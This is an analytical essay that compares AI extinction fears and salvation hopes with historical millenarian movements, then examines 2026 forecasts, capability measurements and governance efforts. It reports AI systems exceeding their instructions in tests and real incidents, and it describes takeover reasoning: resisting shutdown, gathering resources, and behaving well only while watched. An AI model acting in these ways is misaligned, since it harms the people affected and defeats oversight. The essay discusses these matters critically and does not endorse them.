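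### Point by point

William Miller's prediction for 1844 is a useful comparison because it is well documented. The table sets it beside the two beliefs about AI that critics tend to merge.

| | Miller's prediction | Fear that AI will kill everyone | Hope of salvation through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The Bible | Arguments, experiments and expert judgement | Trends in technology, projected far ahead |
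| Proposed mechanism | God acts | People lose control of systems with conflicting aims | Machines improve until people can merge with them |
| Can anyone test it beforehand? | No, only the arithmetic | Some steps, but not the final one | Some trends, but not immortality |
| Date or probability? | A date | Usually a probability and a wide range of dates | Often a date, such as Kurzweil's 2045 |
| Can people prevent the disaster? | No | Most believers think so | Many think progress cannot be stopped |
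| Who expects to be saved? | True believers | Nobody, if it happens | Those who get the technology in time |

The largest difference is that people who fear extinction from AI have to explain how it would happen. Miller did not have to explain how the world would burn, because God could do it in any way. The case for AI extinction depends on a series of steps. Companies would have to build systems that are better than people at nearly everything. Training would have to leave at least one of them with aims its developers did not intend. That system would then have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both are useful for almost any aim. Finally, people would have to fail to stop it. A critic can reject any of these steps without rejecting the others, for instance by doubting that such a system would pursue a fixed aim at all. Each extra step makes the whole account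 less likely to be true, but people can argue about each one with evidence.

The sources of authority for these claims differ less than the table may suggest. Miller published his calculation so that anyone with a Bible could check it. Most people who fear AI have not run an experiment themselves and trust researchers who have. But AI research can produce new evidence, including results the researchers don't welcome, whereas the Book of Daniel contained no new evidence in 1844.

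Moynihan contrasts averting an end with awaiting one. He writes that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it, leaving a physical world with nobody to value anything. People who work on AI safety "emphatically want to avert" that outcome, but some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, seem to welcome the replacement of humanity. Moynihan suspects this is partly a bid for attention. On this point the accelerationists are closer to the religious tradition. He compares them with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who tried to become godlike by rejecting moral restraint.

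Wanting to avert the end does not make a belief secular, however. Hughes contrasts believers who think nobody can affect God's timetable with those who think people must first do certain things. The Xhosa thought the dead would rise only if everyone killed their cattle, and Dorothy Martin's group thought they had prevented a flood by spreading light. When such a prophecy fails, believers can always say that others did too little or that they themselves did enough. If no AI catastrophe comes, people who warned of one could also say they did enough.

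The comparison also fits hopes for AI better than fears of it when it concerns who is saved. Moravec wrote that humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might routinely be eaten, in effect, by machines for their matter and energy. Thelot objects that only the rich could afford to escape, which is a fair complaint about Moravec's future. The complaint doesn't apply to the fear of extinction, because people who believe in that danger expect to die with everyone else. Their belief promises them no private reward, so wishful thinking explains it less well. Still, one person can hold both the hope and the fear. Brennan says many advocates of AI safety believe AI could either kill everyone or let people live as "immortal superbeings", and for them a great deal depends on surviving the transition.

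### Do forecasters just move the date?

When a prophecy fails, believers often set a new date, and sceptics suspect, with some reason, that AI forecasters do the same. According to Hughes, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that machines with wills of their own would emerge by 2023. No such machine had clearly emerged by then, although Vinge had also written that he would be surprised if machines surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030.

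Moving a predicted date later is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year. She will estimate that it is as likely as not to happen within about six and a half years. If a year passes without the event, she will still give it six and a half years, so her predicted date moves a year later even though her view hasn't changed. But if the 10% were right, the chance of 20 uneventful years would be about 12%, so by then she should seriously doubt her figure. An honest forecaster should also move the date earlier when the evidence points that way, and give reasons for moving it in either direction.

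The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027 and people may lose control soon afterwards. In December 2025 the group updated its model, which moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later. It explained that it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research while automating only part of it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) then moved the forecast earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coders went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

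Outsiders could check the stated reason for the April change. New results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, led the forecasters to estimate that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every four to four and a half months, faster than they had assumed. The December change rested more on judgement, since the group had mainly rethought its model. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would need to be to replace the engineers, partly because current coding tools impressed him, a reason that outsiders can assess less easily than a measurement.

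Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, give the sceptics more support. According to 80,000 Hours, users in 2020 expected AGI in about fifty years, but by December 2024 their median was 2031. In July 2026 the site showed October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a less demanding standard. The median for AGI moved decades closer in four years, and has since receded about as fast as time has passed. Metaculus users need not explain their predictions, so nobody can say exactly why the median moved. The large shift to earlier dates came in years when language models improved dramatically, which suggests that users were responding to evidence. The later drift could reflect careful updating, or a predicted date that keeps receding as time passes.

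The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates in response to measurements, and the record does not support the charge that they only postpone. The Millerites changed their date by rereading Daniel and correcting a sum, and no observation of the world could have brought it forward or persuaded them to give it up. The forecasters have not yet shown that they would abandon their underlying claim if the measurements stayed disappointing for years, though nothing so far has required them to.

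### What the measurements show

METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and calculates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In March METR corrected a fault in its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the pace the AI Futures group estimated. By May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

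The comparison fails where outsiders can check the evidence for AI progress, which they couldn't do for apocalyptic prophecies. Someone who doubts METR's numbers can run the AI systems on other tasks and see whether the trend holds. Christians who expected Christ's return had no way to measure each year how much closer it was, and nobody outside Dorothy Martin's group could measure the approach of the flying saucer they expected.

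Researchers can also test some of the claims about AI behaviour. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the system carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is direct evidence that a capable system may exceed its instructions, which is one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

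But none of these results comes close to showing that AI will kill everyone. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work, and a 50% success rate would be poor for a system trying to overpower a government that fought back. The attacks took place in a simulation without the usual safeguards, and a system that oversteps its task isn't necessarily seeking power over people.

A person can accept every measurement of AI capability and still reasonably think extinction unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone gives a 50% chance that AI will become capable enough to take over, a 30% chance that such a system would then have dangerous aims, and a 30% chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give 4.5%. If better measurements raised the first figure to 90%, the result would be 8.1%, and certainty about capability would raise it only to 9%. The remaining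 disagreement is about the other two figures, for which there is much less evidence.

### Where the likeness is real

People who fear extinction from AI see the stakes as total, as Miller and the Anabaptists of Münster did. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that defied an international ban on training powerful AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres asks in Truthdig what could be "off the table" for someone who reasons like this. Yudkowsky was calling for states to enforce a treaty, as Bernard Baruch wanted them to do for atomic energy, not for private violence. But if the chance of extinction is small, or the bombing would not prevent it, he would be risking millions of lives for very little.

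Hughes warned in 2008 that violence could follow when believers give particular scientists or firms a special role in the catastrophe. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who, according to Religion News Service, feared that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", while people in AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". One attack is weak evidence about a whole movement, but people who describe named individuals as about to kill everyone should expect that some listener may act on what they say.

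In AI concern, as in apocalyptic religion, a small group claims to see what others miss. In Thelot's account, the AI researcher plays the saviour, the only person able to make the machine safe. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, names as a forerunner Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Specialists sometimes see a danger first, as Franck's committee did in 1945. But the committee was less reliable about politics than about physics, and researchers who know how to train a model have no special knowledge of how governments will respond. In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp ask scholars of human extinction to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow better methods from other fields, and include more people in the judgements. Scholars could do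 this without first agreeing on how large the danger is.

Pressure on dissenters is harder to assess, because most of the evidence is anecdotal. Hughes observed that millenarians often treat people with a slightly different version of the faith as worse than open enemies. Brennan recognises something like this among rationalists and effective altruists, and describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". The pressure seems to have limits, since the two halves still attend the same parties, and Torres left the movement and became one of its fiercest critics. But a researcher whose friends, employer and funders all share one view may still have a lot to lose by doubting it. Lazar accuses critics of a similar fault, saying that Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replies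 that some anger at a dangerous and powerful movement is justified.

Finally, nobody can fully test the central claim in advance. Researchers can measure what a system does under supervision, but the claim is about what it would do once people could no longer correct it. A capable system might behave well only while it was being watched, so people can explain away good behaviour as deceit, much as Camping explained away an uneventful day in May as an invisible judgement. People who fear AI can guard against this by saying beforehand which results would reassure them, because tests are uninformative if good and bad results both make someone more worried.

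## What do people who think AI decisive do now, and which earlier choices do they repeat?

Some people who expect AI to transform or end human life have stopped saving for retirement, and others have left university. Companies and governments have mostly promised audits and arranged talks while continuing to build AI. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so it is worth asking what each choice will leave people with if the expected event does not come on time. Millerite farmers should have asked the same question about their own choices in October 1844.

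### Pensions, degrees and children

The evidence that people change their private lives because of AI is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he put nothing into a retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. The same year, Forbes reported that a student who had entered MIT in 2023 left because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated, and went to work for an AI safety organisation. Journalists look for striking cases, so these stories don't show how common such choices are.

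Surveys measure worry better than conduct. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) covered 326 students. Half feared that AI would harm their job prospects, and 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as urgently as pandemics and nuclear war. The survey could not count students who had already left, but many respondents evidently took the danger seriously and stayed at university.

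The table shows how five choices would turn out if AI advanced slowly. The savings figures assume that a person would otherwise save $5,000 a year from age 30 to 65 and earn 5% a year above inflation.

| Choice | Result if AI advances slowly | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing from 30 to 40 | About $213,000 less at 65 | Yes, by saving about $4,500 a year more from 40 |
| Save nothing from 30 to 55 | About $389,000 less at 65 | Hardly, since it takes about $31,000 a year more from 55 |
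| Take a year's leave from university to work on AI | A later degree and some work experience | Usually, by going back |
| Retrain in computer security | Skills that employers still want | Usually |
| Wait from 37 to 40 to have a child | Possibly no child | Perhaps never |

Even a pessimist has good reason to keep saving. A dollar that a 35-year-old saves grows to $4.32 by 65, so if she thinks there is an even chance that she will never use it, she can still expect $2.16. Savings lose their value if everyone dies, or if AI makes everyone so rich that nobody needs them. But if AI instead lowers wages without causing either outcome, which it might, people who own assets would be better off than people who have only their wages.

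A decision about children is harder to assess. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked childless Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children for their reasons, and 38% named concerns about the state of the world as a major one. Those concerns include war, politics and much else, so the figure does not show how many people had AI in mind. Some couples think it wrong to have a child who may not live to grow up, and no calculation of returns can settle that moral question. But couples who are only waiting until they are more certain may wait too long. Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years, which is much longer than anyone's fertile years. For a couple in their late thirties, waiting comes closest to the irreversible sacrifices of earlier movements, because they may no longer be able to have children when they learn that they were wrong about the date.

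### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for slower development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

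Like Franck's committee in 1945, the employees knew the technology from working on it but could not bind their employers. Amodei may have reached his view independently of their letter, despite the similar titles.

Amodei's order makes sense because the first step needs nobody else's consent. The first step is also the only one of the three that slows nothing down. An evaluator inside a company may discover that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to decide to stop. The second step would require rivals to agree on how fast to compete, which could violate competition law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has already warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

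Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

In Anthropic's defence, a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic can also consistently refuse to slow down by itself while wanting everyone to slow down together. But the new condition makes safety depend on an estimate of how close rivals are, and similar estimates were badly wrong during the missile gap. Rivals keep their best work secret, and a company that wants to continue can nearly always find a reason to think one is close behind. Letting an outsider check the estimate would make the condition more credible.

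### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration now prefers for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to Baker Botts, it has four layers:

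1. Companies monitor their models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it. Officials and the signatories set some dates on 3 December, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. After two months the accord had produced a timetable, but none of its deadlines had yet arrived.

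The accord is limited, like the Partial Test Ban of 1963, but it is much harder for outsiders to verify. Each company hires the auditor that checks its work, and its own board reviews the findings.

The work on the Y2K bug, in which organisations checked their own systems while a government council coordinated them, is a closer precedent. Like the most useful Y2K repairs, these controls would be worth having even if AI never became much more capable, because AI systems already cause the kind of trouble the controls are meant to prevent. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. But any failed Y2K repair showed up on a fixed date, whereas a company with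 poor AI controls might go years without an incident that outsiders noticed.

Mandatory incident reports would partly make up for this. In October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had adopted its charter by mid-month. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Clayton told an interviewer that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the damage. The FTC is separately investigating several AI companies under existing law. These efforts could matter more than the voluntary accord because a government can punish companies that break the law.

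### Washington and Beijing

Also in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both governments (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a November speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

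Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan that the two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

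By the end of November the two governments had announced a warning channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. The understanding may still have some effect, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its armed forces, but those reasons could weaken in a war. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. A commander who is short of time may approve whatever the AI recommends, and both sides could then claim that a human had been involved.

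The incident channel probably has more lasting value. It costs little, and it could help calm an ordinary cyber crisis even if AI advanced slowly. In this respect the dialogue resembles the expert talks and Pugwash meetings that preceded the test ban. But those scientists had a specific problem to solve, how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the AI dialogue still needs one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, Gilad Abiri suggests the question of what developers must do before they release a system.

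### The case for racing

Bessent defended competition as well as talks, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. Trump put the general argument more simply at a press conference on 20 November: "Whoever wins SI wins" (CBS News, quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The argument assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI soon and that the first to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage. If both assumptions are right, a country that holds back gives up the chance to decide how people use the technology without preventing it from being built.

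This argument is stronger than the Manhattan Project's was in 1944. Germany had long since given up on building a bomb by then, whereas Chinese companies are developing advanced AI. It is less certain how close they are. Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips. If Chinese developers as a whole were that far behind, American companies could spend several months on safety without losing their lead. But Chinese developers may be much closer, since they can buy or rent foreign chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and that China objected.

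In a close race, a competitor has more to lose by stopping, but continuing is also more dangerous. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, discusses both problems in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race and finds that it is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. It also finds that investing in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner. In another, Ord doubts that a leader could wait until just before building powerful AI and then use its head start to make the AI safe. Spies and leaks kept rivals close behind the Manhattan Project despite the security at Los Alamos, and he expects the same with AI.

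Whether racing makes sense depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster that harms everyone. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first if it is careful, and the world has a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. If it races, its chance of being first rises to 95%, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 10%. Racing then cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 15 percentage points and adds five points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is worth doing only if a Chinese victory would be at least a third as bad as the catastrophe. These numbers are invented to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone will find it hard to believe that losing to China would be a third as bad, while someone who considers extinction very unlikely may think racing adds almost nothing to the risk.

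### Are small measures too slow?

Some politicians think audits and talks cannot keep up with the technology. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027."

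History gives her some support. Five years passed between the Geneva experts' report on detecting nuclear tests and the Partial Test Ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, opened twelve years after Hiroshima. If the length of task AI can handle keeps doubling every four to four and a half months, as the AI Futures Project estimated, it will become 40 to 64 times as long during two years of negotiation. The trend may well end sooner, and AI that can handle longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, but negotiators could easily finish a treaty written for the previous generation of systems.

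But however large the danger, Ansari's proposal can do little to reduce it while the people who would have to agree refuse. Like the Emergency Committee's call for world government in 1947, it asks for the whole solution at once from governments that have shown no sign of accepting it. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An American ban would also do little about Chinese systems unless China joined it.

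Ansari is asking for less than the scientists did in one important respect. A world government would have commanded the Soviet army, while a pause in AI development would leave both countries their armies, their existing AI and the option of starting again, so it would be much easier to reverse. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for developing advanced models, so the two governments could restrain most of the work. This makes a pause more practical than world government was, though they would still need a way to check on each other.

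People can ask for a pause without delaying smaller measures, unless they insist, as the Emergency Committee did, that nothing less is realistic. For example, a legislator can argue for a ban and still vote to require incident reports.

### Where nuclear lessons transfer poorly

Hatz defends comparisons with nuclear history, but the works in her review identify several differences that make it risky to copy nuclear agreements.

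Private companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023, and only two built by governments. In 1946, by contrast, Baruch and Gromyko negotiated over mines and bomb factories that their governments owned or could easily control. Trump and Xi would have to make companies keep any promise about development, and some of those companies would lose large profits. Governments do regulate private nuclear power stations and airlines, and Hatz finds researchers fairly optimistic about using similar domestic rules for AI safety. One such rule would require developers to show that a risk is below a fixed limit before they proceed. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the rule in the Outer Space Treaty that makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

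People can also copy software. A country that wants a bomb has to move fuel, equipment and scientists, which other governments can often detect. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove the built-in safeguards for little money. Nobody can undo the release, just as nobody can undo killing the last of a herd, so the cautious choice is to delay it.

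AI chips are easier to control than AI software, because they are physical and few companies can make them. Many proposals would therefore control chips the way nuclear agreements control uranium. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden stock, and controlling chips would not stop anyone from copying a finished model.

AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Critics of the comparison argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger because they had seen what a bomb did to a city. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, considers this account too simple. Several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and Eisenhower promoted the agency partly to turn public attention towards peaceful uses of the atom. She is right that the shock was not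 enough, since governments failed to agree on international control the year after Hiroshima. The test ban owed more to fallout, a smaller harm that scientists could measure. The AI break-ins of 2026 may have a similar effect because, although they killed nobody, they gave officials something specific to investigate.

Verification is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but software changes quickly, and the same model can help design a medicine or a poison. Röhrlich replies that the line between peaceful and military nuclear work was never as clear as people now suppose, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where it lay. But inspectors could at least measure the nuclear material in dispute, and there is no comparable measurement for a dangerous AI model. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews,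 is more hopeful. He thinks that if governments focus on chips and develop the inspection methods in advance, they could reduce the problem to one they have already managed with nuclear weapons.

Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because it shows which measures are unlikely to work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That justifies studying the Baruch Plan, but it gives little reason to expect the plan's successors to succeed. Her review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If they are right, the United States and China may not accept strict limits on AI until each believes that the race threatens its own survival, and by then the most dangerous systems might already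 exist.
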